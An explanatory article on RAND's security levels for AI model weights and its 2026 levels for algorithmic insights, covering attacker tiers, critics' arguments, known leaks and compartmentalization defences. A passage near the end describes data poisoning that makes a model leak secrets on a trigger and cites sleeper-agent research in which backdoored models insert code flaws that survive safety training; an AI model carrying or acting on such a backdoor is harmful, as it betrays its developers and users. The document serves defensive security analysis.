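# Criticisms of RAND's security levels as the AI industry's reference standard

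## What are RAND's security levels, and who uses them?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in California, proposed five security levels for companies that build advanced AI. Each level corresponds to the most capable attacker that a company could probably keep from stealing the weights of its AI model. The levels range from SL1, at which a company can hold off hobbyists, to SL5, at which it could plausibly hold off the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Some developers have since written the levels into their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of their models.

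A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, two of the RAND report's authors, describe them in *AI Weights*, an article in the trade publication SecurityWeek, as "a very, very long series of numbers", sometimes trillions of them, which hold everything the model has learned from its data. For the largest models of 2024, the file containing the weights already ran to terabytes by outside estimates. Anyone who has this file, suitable hardware and the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit) can run the model.

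A thief who copies that file avoids the cost of training the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The thief would still need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The developer also loses control over how the stolen copy is used. When customers reach a model through the company's servers, the company can block dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It cannot do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and it cannot get the copy back. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French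 company Mistral in 2024.

### The five levels and their attackers

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both published policies that matched safeguards to the risks of a model. Such policies often stated which attackers a company should be able to keep out, but they did not yet contain concrete plans for doing so. Nevo and five co-authors wanted companies and policymakers to have a common way to discuss how much security different measures actually provide.

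Each of RAND's security levels stands for protection against the attack tier with the same number. The five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, rank attacks by the attacker's people, skill, time, money and existing access. The table condenses the definitions as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report that renames the security levels WSL1 to WSL5 and adds a second scale for algorithmic secrets.

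| Level and tier | Attacks the system should withstand | People and time | Budget, up to | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 / OC1 | Amateur attempts, such as those of hobbyist hackers | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| SL2 / OC2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals, including capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
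| SL3 / OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
| SL4 / OC4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
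| SL5 / OC5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years | $1 billion | State resources, plus infrastructure and access developed over decades |

An operation belongs to OC4 if it is roughly as capable as 100 such people with a year and $10 million, whoever is behind it. RAND treats the tier names as examples, and the definitions take precedence. The tiers mark unevenly spaced points on a continuum. The budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, but tenfold between the other consecutive tiers.

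Unlike the other tiers, OC3 includes both outside crime groups and a company's own employees. Their attacks are quite different, but RAND's team grouped them because it judged that a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. A company at SL2 is therefore not claiming to defend against insiders, even though RAND regards them as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

SL4 and SL5 differ more in how badly the attacker wants the model than in which country is attacking. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5, saying that a system at that level "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart its attackers, whereas one at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" them. In 2024, RAND thought that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that none would get there without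 help from national security agencies.

### How RAND built the scale

The table is based mostly on expert judgement. RAND's team interviewed 32 people (31 according to the report's conclusion): six government information security specialists, six prominent security-industry experts, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two insider-threat specialists. More than half of them worked or had worked at the kind of company whose security the levels describe. This gave the team a view of how these companies operate, but it also means that people from the industry had a large influence on the industry's own standard.

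The team compiled 38 attack vectors from the interviews and the literature and sorted them into nine categories. Each vector is a distinct technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. Many are ordinary computer crimes, such as attacking unpatched software or using stolen passwords. Others exploit people (by bribery, extortion or a planted job candidate), suppliers or physical access. Some of these are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Five vectors are specific to AI, including model extraction, in which an attacker recovers a model's parameters by querying it, and distillation, in which an attacker trains another model on the original's outputs. The team included a technique if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts reported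 real uses that were not public.

The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each attacker tier, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each rating estimated how likely the technique was to succeed in a single operation by the most capable kind of actor in that tier, against an average technology company with only SL1 protections. Success meant real progress towards the weights, even if the attacker still had further steps to take. The team showed experts its tentative scores, collected objections and held workshops in person. Many experts offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors, so the published scores are a "center of mass" of opinion and not an average. The team overruled experts only where the record contradicted them, for instance when someone thought an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. The team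 used the scores to help decide which defences went into each level.

RAND judged eight of the 38 attack vectors likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. It highlights these eight because a company that has worried only about criminals may never have considered them.

The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted on limiting access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. On AI-specific attacks, they agreed mainly that nobody could be sure how feasible these were. SL2 is therefore a fairly firm reference point, while SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed guesses. The round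 figures in the table somewhat obscure this difference.

### A level's goal and its benchmark

Each level has a goal, which is to keep out a particular kind of attacker, and a benchmark. The benchmark lists concrete measures that the experts estimate a system needs, at minimum, to meet that goal.

Each level adds to the requirements of the one below. At SL2 a company keeps weights only on servers, stores its encryption keys in a dedicated management system and brings in outside reviewers. At SL3 authorised staff can reach the weights only through a software interface that makes copying hard, and the company runs a programme against insider threats. SL4 adds hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store, along with confidential computing, which decrypts data only inside a protected enclave while the machine works on it. At SL5 the company keeps all weights not in production use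 on a network with no connection to the outside world. SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight.

A company may reach the goal by means not on the list. It may also complete the list and still miss the goal, because each vector is a separate route to the weights, and one overlooked copy on a weaker machine can defeat an otherwise thorough defence. RAND therefore described the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expected to correct them over time.

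Google relies on this distinction. A footnote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties its security levels to RAND's goals and principles and expressly excludes the benchmarks. This lets Google's engineers adopt better measures as they become available, but it makes Google's commitment harder for outsiders to check. An auditor can establish whether a company has an insider-threat programme, but whether the company could likely thwart a crime syndicate is a matter of opinion until one attacks.

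### What RAND left out, and why it put weights first

RAND acknowledges that "the model architecture, training data, and source code" matter for the security of an AI system but places them "beyond this report's purview". It also excludes a model's integrity (protection against tampering), its availability, "the misuse of legitimate APIs" (the interfaces customers use to send requests), and plans for limiting the harm after a theft. The levels don't cover models whose weights the developer has published either, because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

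The levels cover only the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights in five settings: training, research on large trained models, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation's site. Multifactor login, staff training and guarded offices also protect whatever else is on the network, and each benchmark has a section on sensitive assets other than weights. A company that adopts these measures will therefore make its source code safer too, but the levels don't specify which attackers it could keep away from that code.

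RAND gives two reasons for putting the security of weights first. One is the risk from theft. The weights combine every costly input to a model: computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements. A rival needs all of these to reproduce the weights, but a thief needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model, and can then use it without restrictions or monitoring.

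The other reason is that weights are more feasible to protect than architectures or training data. An architecture is a small amount of information that an engineer can memorize and take elsewhere, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often come from public sources or commercial brokers, so the developer does not have exclusive control of them. Weights are large files, which makes copying them slower and easier to notice. Most people who use weights don't need to read the whole file, so a company can put them behind an interface that answers queries and resists copying.

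These are good reasons to start with weights, but they don't establish that a developer could safely lose the rest. The feasibility argument is that an hour of defensive work achieves more for weights, even though the architecture is easier to steal. RAND concludes by calling for further analysis of the components beyond the weights, which suggests that it saw the 2024 scale as part of the work needed.

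### Which developers use the levels

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks. These frameworks are acquiring legal force. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply one to the EU's AI Office, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, but regulators could come to hold a company to a security level it writes into its framework.

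Fewer companies explicitly use the levels than their reputation as an industry standard would suggest. Google relies on them most. Version 3.1 of its framework, still the newest in September according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026), recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. For models that could add to severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", Google's own category, which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to SL2. Google allows itself weaker security than it recommends where comparable models from other companies are less well protected. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance,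 says that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy turned RAND's SL4 into an "industry-wide" recommendation without lowering any existing protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, has a chapter of such recommendations. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a compilation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that Magic, a developer of coding models, also drew its planned measures from the RAND report. Only Google's and Magic's security passages name RAND in METR's excerpts, though other policies may cite it in parts that METR did not include. Microsoft's passage promises protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is close to the definition of SL3, while the technology company G42 numbers its security levels on its own scale.

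Critics of the scheme object mainly to its focus on weights. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper, may be worth as much to a rival, but the levels include no goal for protecting them, and critics dispute RAND's decision to leave them for later. Critics also doubt that the levels do enough to protect models a company uses only in-house, or to prevent distillation (training a competing model on a model's outputs) and side-channel attacks (which exploit unintended signals, such as the timing and size of encrypted messages). RAND's text covers internal use as one of its five settings and lists both kinds of attack among its 38 vectors, so the dispute on these points is over whether the defences in the benchmarks are strong enough. The attacker tiers are defined by human experts and dollars, which may be the wrong measures once AI systems can do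 much of the hacking. The scale also dates from 2024 and may adapt too slowly to new attacks if many companies copy it into their policies.

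## Why do critics say algorithmic secrets need as much protection as weights?

Critics who want developers to guard algorithmic secrets as strictly as weights argue that a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Stolen weights provide only one finished model, which reveals only some of the techniques used to make it and loses value as better models appear.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the benefit of a stolen method a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A company that had stolen this technique before its inventors published it would have gained no model to deploy, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more usable. Their broad definition of such know-how includes new architectures, ways of curating training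 data, techniques applied after the main training run, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its tasks.

### How much better methods are worth

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less computing power a developer needs to reach the same performance. RAND's 2026 report cites an estimate that this requirement halved about every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The same report puts growth in training compute for leading models at roughly fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods would then account for about two-fifths of the combined growth.

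Newer estimates are mostly higher, and they vary widely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale using scores from 38 benchmarks. They then looked at families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training recipe, to see how much capability extra compute adds on its own. They attributed any improvement that compute could not explain to better methods. Their central estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, but estimates from the three Llama families ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold.

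In February 2026, a review in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gave a best guess of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress in training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest central estimate. It measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, which is what matters to a developer trying to catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running models about threefold a year.

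These rates measure the progress of the whole field, including everything researchers published, so they can't be read as the value of a theft. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace the gains from 2012 to 2023 to particular innovations. Of the gains it could reconstruct, 88 percent (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes that were public knowledge. One was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

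A thief gains only the difference between the victim's methods and the ones it already knows. If a rival's methods are seven months behind, stealing all of the victim's methods would cut the rival's compute needs by a factor of about 1.8 if methods improve at the rate RAND cites, or 3.8 if they improve tenfold a year. Chinese models have trailed American ones in overall capability by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag in methods alone could be shorter or longer, since Chinese companies also have less compute. Even so, cutting compute needs by a factor of two to four would be a large saving on training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

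### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding both

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for protecting both assets in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He calls RAND's report on weights the best public resource on defending against state attackers, but he thinks companies need to secure their algorithmic secrets years before they need the same security for weights.

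He argued that developers were already working out the techniques AGI would depend on in 2024, before the weights of an AGI system existed. He thought that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would do little for China. Developers were running short of useful text to train on, and he expected them to get past this "data wall" with new methods, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data. A rival without those methods would be stuck however many chips it bought. Leading companies had also stopped publishing their advances, so he expected the gap between their methods and public ones to widen.

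Aschenbrenner estimated that American secrets could be worth as much to China as ten to a hundred times more compute. He assumed that methods improve about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) each year, so a tenfold advantage requires a two-year lead and a hundredfold advantage requires four. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, but a seven-month lead is worth only about a factor of two. He could answer that the lead is short because the secrets leaked, and data on capabilities can't be used to tell whether that is true. His more modest comparison holds up better. He guessed that American export controls on chips raise compute costs for Chinese companies perhaps threefold, which about a year's worth of stolen methods would cancel out.

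In 2024, Aschenbrenner described security for algorithmic secrets as close to nonexistent. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, that companies hardly vetted staff or separated teams, and that researchers talked about their work at parties in San Francisco. Some of this comes from rumour, and he quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was downloading everything nightly, for which Andreessen gave no evidence. But Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be protected, since probably only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough. He points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation.

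### AI 2027's separate scale for secrets

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. It splits RAND's scale into weights security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and secrets security levels (SSL1 to SSL5). Both keep RAND's attacker tiers, with minor changes, but Dean replaced RAND's "can likely thwart" with numbers. A company is at a given WSL if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attacker of that tier who tries to steal its best model's weights in under two months.

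The test for secrets is different because a company cannot expect to prevent every leak. The test covers the most useful 10 kilobytes of what the company learned in the past month, written as plain text or code. The company is at a given SSL if there is a 95 percent chance that an attacker of that tier gets no more than 1 kilobyte of this material, which is about 170 words of English prose.

Dean compares a kilobyte of secrets with a 2-terabyte weight file and writes that stealing the secrets takes "around a million times" less bandwidth. The correct factor is two billion, because 2 terabytes is 2 × 10^12 bytes and a kilobyte is 10^3 bytes. To steal the weights in a month, a thief would have to move about 770 kilobytes every second without anyone noticing, while stealing the secrets in the same time would take only one byte every 43 minutes.

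If a company set RAND's SL4 cap on data leaving the weight store so low that copying 2 terabytes would take ten years, a kilobyte would still get through in under a fifth of a second. The correct figure therefore supports Dean's point more strongly than Dean's own figure does, and shows that a company can't protect secrets by strengthening the defences it built for weights.

Many more people can also leak an algorithmic secret than can leak weights. Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading American company have fairly broad access to its algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. Some outsiders could get the secrets without an employee's help, by reading the company's messaging platform or bribing an office cleaner. Dean suggests that a $5,000 bribe might be enough. That is well within the OC2 budget of $10,000, so a company where such a bribe would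 work has not reached SSL2. Dean put the same companies at WSL2 for their weights, with Google possibly at WSL3.

Dean's figures also show why the top of the scale is hard to reach. The forecast assumes that 0.5 percent of these employees are passing information to a foreign power, based roughly on the share of spies in the Manhattan Project. That would mean five spies among 1,000 people. If the company limited access to 200 people, the chance of at least one spy among them would still be 63 percent at the same rate. The rate is little more than a guess, but even half that rate would leave the chance at more than a third.

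Dean's test is a clearer way to think about the problem than RAND's wording, but it would be hard to use in an audit. Nobody can rank a month of research by usefulness with much confidence, because the importance of an idea often becomes clear only later. The test also covers only the latest month, so a company could pass it while losing older secrets, including the ones its current models depend on.

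### Known thefts and leaks

OpenAI's 2023 breach is the clearest example of a company losing secrets but not weights. Early that year, a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. On a scale that covers only weights, this would count as a security success. Fortune (2024) adds that OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but not the FBI or the public, and that the hacker had no known link to a foreign government. The breach prompted Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, to warn its board about foreign espionage.

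Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than two thousand pages of confidential documents by copying them to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, says Ding pasted material into the Notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. This know-how is used to build and run large models, but it is quite different from the training methods that most worry Aschenbrenner and Dean. Ding told potential investors in China that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

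In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

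The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding's defence, but it reflects badly on Google's security, which Aschenbrenner thought was probably the best of any AI developer. A disorganised insider took documents out for about a year. An intelligence agency with a recruit in the same job would presumably have been more effective.

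On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for programming with AI. Nolan (2026) puts the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. VentureBeat (2026) traces it to a 59.8-megabyte debugging file that Anthropic had left in a public software package. An intern at another company posted a link to the code, and within hours copies had spread across the code-sharing site GitHub. The code was for the tool that surrounds the model, and RAND's 2026 definition of algorithmic insights also covers such code. RAND's levels rank attackers, so a leak that needed no attacker is hard to place on them.

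Nolan reports that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 other files open to the public days earlier. One was a draft announcement of a model that the company said posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. This matters for Aschenbrenner's argument about timing. In 2024 he could reasonably say that the weights of current models were worth little to a foreign state, but by 2026 that was no longer true. His case for protecting secrets early may have been right at the time, but it no longer supports putting them ahead of weights.

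These three cases show that secrets get out by ordinary routes. They are weak evidence of harm, because none of the accounts links a stolen or leaked secret to a competing model. They are also the cases that became public, through a prosecution, a newspaper's sources and an obvious blunder, and a spy who remembers what colleagues say in meetings would leave much less to find.

### How long a secret lasts, and who can use it

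Weights often go out of date faster than methods, so the common objection that methods go out of date applies to weights as well. Developers still build on the transformer, which dates from 2017, but hardly anyone would bother to steal a model from that year. According to RAND's 2026 report, some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others stay valuable for years.

Rivals also rediscover methods without stealing them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a repeating cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then the others work out what it did, copy the main advances and close the gap. "Nothing stays secret forever", it concludes. Some secrets are visible in the product. Once OpenAI had released a model that reasons at length before it answers, everyone could see that the idea worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek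 seemed to catch up within months. A training trick that leaves no trace in a model's behaviour should stay secret longer.

Because rivals can rediscover algorithmic secrets on their own, stealing them mostly saves a rival time, so the importance of a theft depends on how much a few months matter. Aschenbrenner thinks they could matter enormously, because a lead of one or two years would let the leading developer slow down to deal with safety problems, while a lead of one or two months would not. This is a good argument for secrecy if AI is about to improve very quickly. If progress is slower, a rival that catches up half a year early mainly hurts the business of the company it stole from.

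Staff turnover is a more serious difficulty for the critics. Engineers who change employers take what they remember with them, without any intrusion. Aschenbrenner himself had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had sent recruiting emails to almost everyone named on the paper about Google's Gemini model. A company could spend heavily on keeping hackers out and then lose the same secrets to a recruiter. This is part of RAND's 2024 case for putting weights first. Protecting secrets is still useful, because a recruit brings only one person's memory, while an intruder in a messaging system can read what hundreds of people wrote.

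Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is useful only to an actor with enough compute, data and engineering talent, although a thief who lacks these could sell it to someone who has them. Developers differ widely in how much compute they have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Some methods also help mainly at large scale. When Gundlach and colleagues compared small transformers with LSTMs, the transformers needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Their estimates for today's large models extrapolate a long way from these small experiments, but the trend suggests that a thief with little compute would gain much less than the headline rates of algorithmic progress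 imply.

Data is another obstacle for a thief. The review in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that most of the measured progress may come from better training data, for which leading developers pay billions of dollars. A stolen document might explain how a company filters and generates its data, but the thief would still have to produce or steal the data.

However, the need for compute also gives a rival with moderate resources a reason to steal algorithmic secrets. A literature review published by Epoch AI found that the largest algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A company that cannot afford those experiments could still use their results. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A thief who learns which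 ideas worked can skip much of the search, including the failed experiments.

The case for equal protection depends on the attacker. A criminal or terrorist group that steals weights gets a working model that it can use unmonitored. It could do little with a new method for training large models, though it might use a technique that improves freely downloadable models with little compute. A major state with its own chips, data and engineers can use both stolen weights and stolen methods, and the methods may well be worth more to it. Equal protection makes most sense against OC4 and OC5 attackers, who are also the hardest to stop from obtaining secrets that an employee can memorize.

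## What did RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights add?

RAND addressed this gap on 20 July 2026, twenty-six months after its report on weights, by publishing *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker tiers and added five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, one for each tier. A company at ISL3, for example, can probably protect its secret techniques from crime syndicates and disloyal employees. Sella Nevo, first author of the 2024 report, also worked on this one.

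### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new "techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve an AI system's performance, efficiency or ease of deployment. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets, computing power and general knowledge that is already public.

The new scale covers architectures and source code that implements a secret technique, both of which RAND left out in 2024. Methods of selecting and cleaning training data also count as insights, but the data themselves still have no security level. Like the 2024 scale, the new one covers theft and leaks but not sabotage.

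How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many employees need it for their work, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Insights range from complete training systems, which may take tens of thousands of lines of code, to tuning tricks that may take a few sentences to describe. RAND saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The transformer's attention mechanism is one of the most valuable ideas in the field, but it is simple enough to give away in a casual conversation.

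The same insight can also exist in several forms at once. A training recipe may be in a code repository, in a design document and in the memories of the people who devised it, and a thief needs only one of these. RAND therefore made each ISL a package of defences meant to protect an insight in all its forms, rather than matching particular defences to particular kinds of insight.

### How RAND set the levels

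The levels rest mainly on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets on how feasible each attack was and how well various defences would work. The team also interviewed eight experts individually and searched the literature. It later asked for comments on a draft, including from people who attend the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

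The team turned the experts' ratings into "gap scores", which compare an attacker's perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defences. If most experts thought that a crime syndicate could carry out a certain attack, but few thought that the draft of level 3 would stop it, the gap would suggest that level 3 was too weak. A gap in the other direction would suggest that the level required more than necessary.

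It is hard to know how far to rely on these scores, because the report describes two ways of producing them. According to the chapter on methods, experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the team pooled and converted to a five-point scale. Such a score measures how many experts agree that an attack is feasible, so an attack that all of them thought barely feasible would get the top score. The chapter on attacks instead describes ratings from 1 to 5. Readers can't use the scores to work out which description is right, because the report refers them to an appendix that doesn't contain any. The 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues included a table of such scores.

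The panel was also smaller than in 2024 and had different expertise. Eight of the 20 members were security engineers or security leaders, three specialised in human intelligence (spying that works through people), and three in hardware security. AI research and AI safety had only one expert each. In 2024, senior staff of frontier AI companies made up nearly half of the panel.

### Why a conversation can be an attack

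Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the 2024 report. By their count, 38 come from that report and six are new: external surveillance, internal surveillance, shoulder surfing, elicitation, risks from former employees, and data poisoning that prepares a model to leak secrets. Distillation no longer has its own entry, but the entry for model extraction describes copying a model's abilities by querying it.

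Most of the new vectors are old espionage techniques. External surveillance means watching or listening from outside the building, for instance with a directional microphone that works at 150 metres. Internal surveillance uses a device hidden inside. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a bug, which American intelligence took seven years to find. Shoulder surfing means reading someone's screen or papers in person. In 2016, testers tried this at 46 companies in eight countries and obtained sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts.

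These techniques were of limited use against weights, because a spy who glimpsed a password would still have to copy the huge weight file unnoticed. But a spy may be able to steal an algorithmic insight just by glimpsing it, since a few lines of code or a diagram on a whiteboard can be enough for a skilled researcher to reproduce the idea.

Elicitation exploits the same fact through conversation. For example, an attacker might pose as a fellow researcher at a conference dinner and steer the talk towards a technical problem that the target has solved. The target may never realise they were targeted. Researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

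Former employees pose a similar problem because they take what they know with them. RAND's example is the 2025 indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, but it doesn't fit very well because Ding uploaded documents while still working for the company. A better example would be someone who remembers a training recipe and uses it in a new job, though such a case is much less likely to end up in court.

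Of the six attacks, only data poisoning is specific to AI. An attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a certain phrase or date, and then copies secrets to a less secure place. The evidence for this attack is indirect. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 rather than 2023, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. They showed that a hidden trigger can survive such training, but did not show that an outsider could use one to steal a developer's research.

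The experts were most worried about human intelligence gathering, especially from employees who accidentally give away information. They also thought that even OC1 amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and compromised open-source software. These attacks require little skill because they mostly rely on the defender's mistakes.

### From need-to-know to separate buildings

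The main defence in RAND's report is compartmentalization, dividing secrets into groups and letting each employee see only the groups they need. To illustrate it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues invent a company in which one team has a training recipe that uses far less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr Chen, on a different team, chooses training data and needs to know how that choice affects the recipe's efficiency. With no protection, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop.

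ISL1 changes this very little. The company runs software that detects intrusions on its laptops and networks, blocks macros (small programs inside office documents), and has staff sign nondisclosure agreements that explicitly cover insights. But it has no compartments, so Chen, any other employee, or anyone who steals an employee's login can still open the full recipe.

At ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with people who need it. Chen asks a manager, the manager asks the other team, and that team's leader sends a summary of how the recipe responds to different data. This depends more on good habits than on technology. The company also bans staff from sending sensitive insights by text message or personal email, and promptly cuts off access when someone leaves.

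ISL3 formalises the compartments, giving each a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own nondisclosure agreement. The recipe belongs to a compartment called ALPINE, and Chen works in SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that omits the techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before. The company also bans personal devices for AI research, screens new employees, and looks for unusual behaviour, such as someone suddenly opening many more files. RAND expects the rules to start interfering with work at this level.

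At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controls every server in SUMMIT still can't read anything in ALPINE. Two people must approve Chen's request, and the copy Chen receives carries a hidden marker that would identify its source if it leaked. The company also circulates slightly altered versions of secret recipes to trace leaks, and requires people in sensitive posts to take holidays so that a stand-in might notice any misuse. Staff must report relationships that could expose them to coercion.

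At ISL5, ALPINE and SUMMIT are in separate shielded facilities with no network between them. Nobody can work in both, and Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Two people carry the summary across on removable media. The company forbids remote work on its insights and may require staff to live on site. It limits access to people with security clearance from a single country, which would seriously restrict a company with an international research staff.

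Even ISL5 doesn't stop an ALPINE researcher from memorising the recipe. RAND concedes that planted employees are hard to detect, and relies on compartments to limit what each one can learn. If 0.5 percent of staff are spies, as Dean guesses, and 1,000 employees can all see every secret, the chance that at least one is a spy is over 99 percent. If the company divides them into 50 compartments of 20 people, each compartment has about a 10 percent chance of containing a spy, so on average spies would reach about a tenth of the compartments. This is a large improvement, but it assumes that people can do their jobs without seeing the other 49 compartments.

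### What a claim of "SL4" now means

The benchmark for each insight level (ISL) includes every measure in the benchmark for the weight level with the same number, plus further measures for insights. Under these benchmarks, a company's insight level can be lower than its weight level but not higher. Stolen weights reveal some of the techniques behind a model, so a company that protects its weights poorly can't fully protect its methods.

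RAND gives the example of a company that aims for WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. If the company succeeds, its weights should withstand most operations by 100 specialists with a year and $10 million, and its insights should withstand one capable hacker with several weeks and $10,000.

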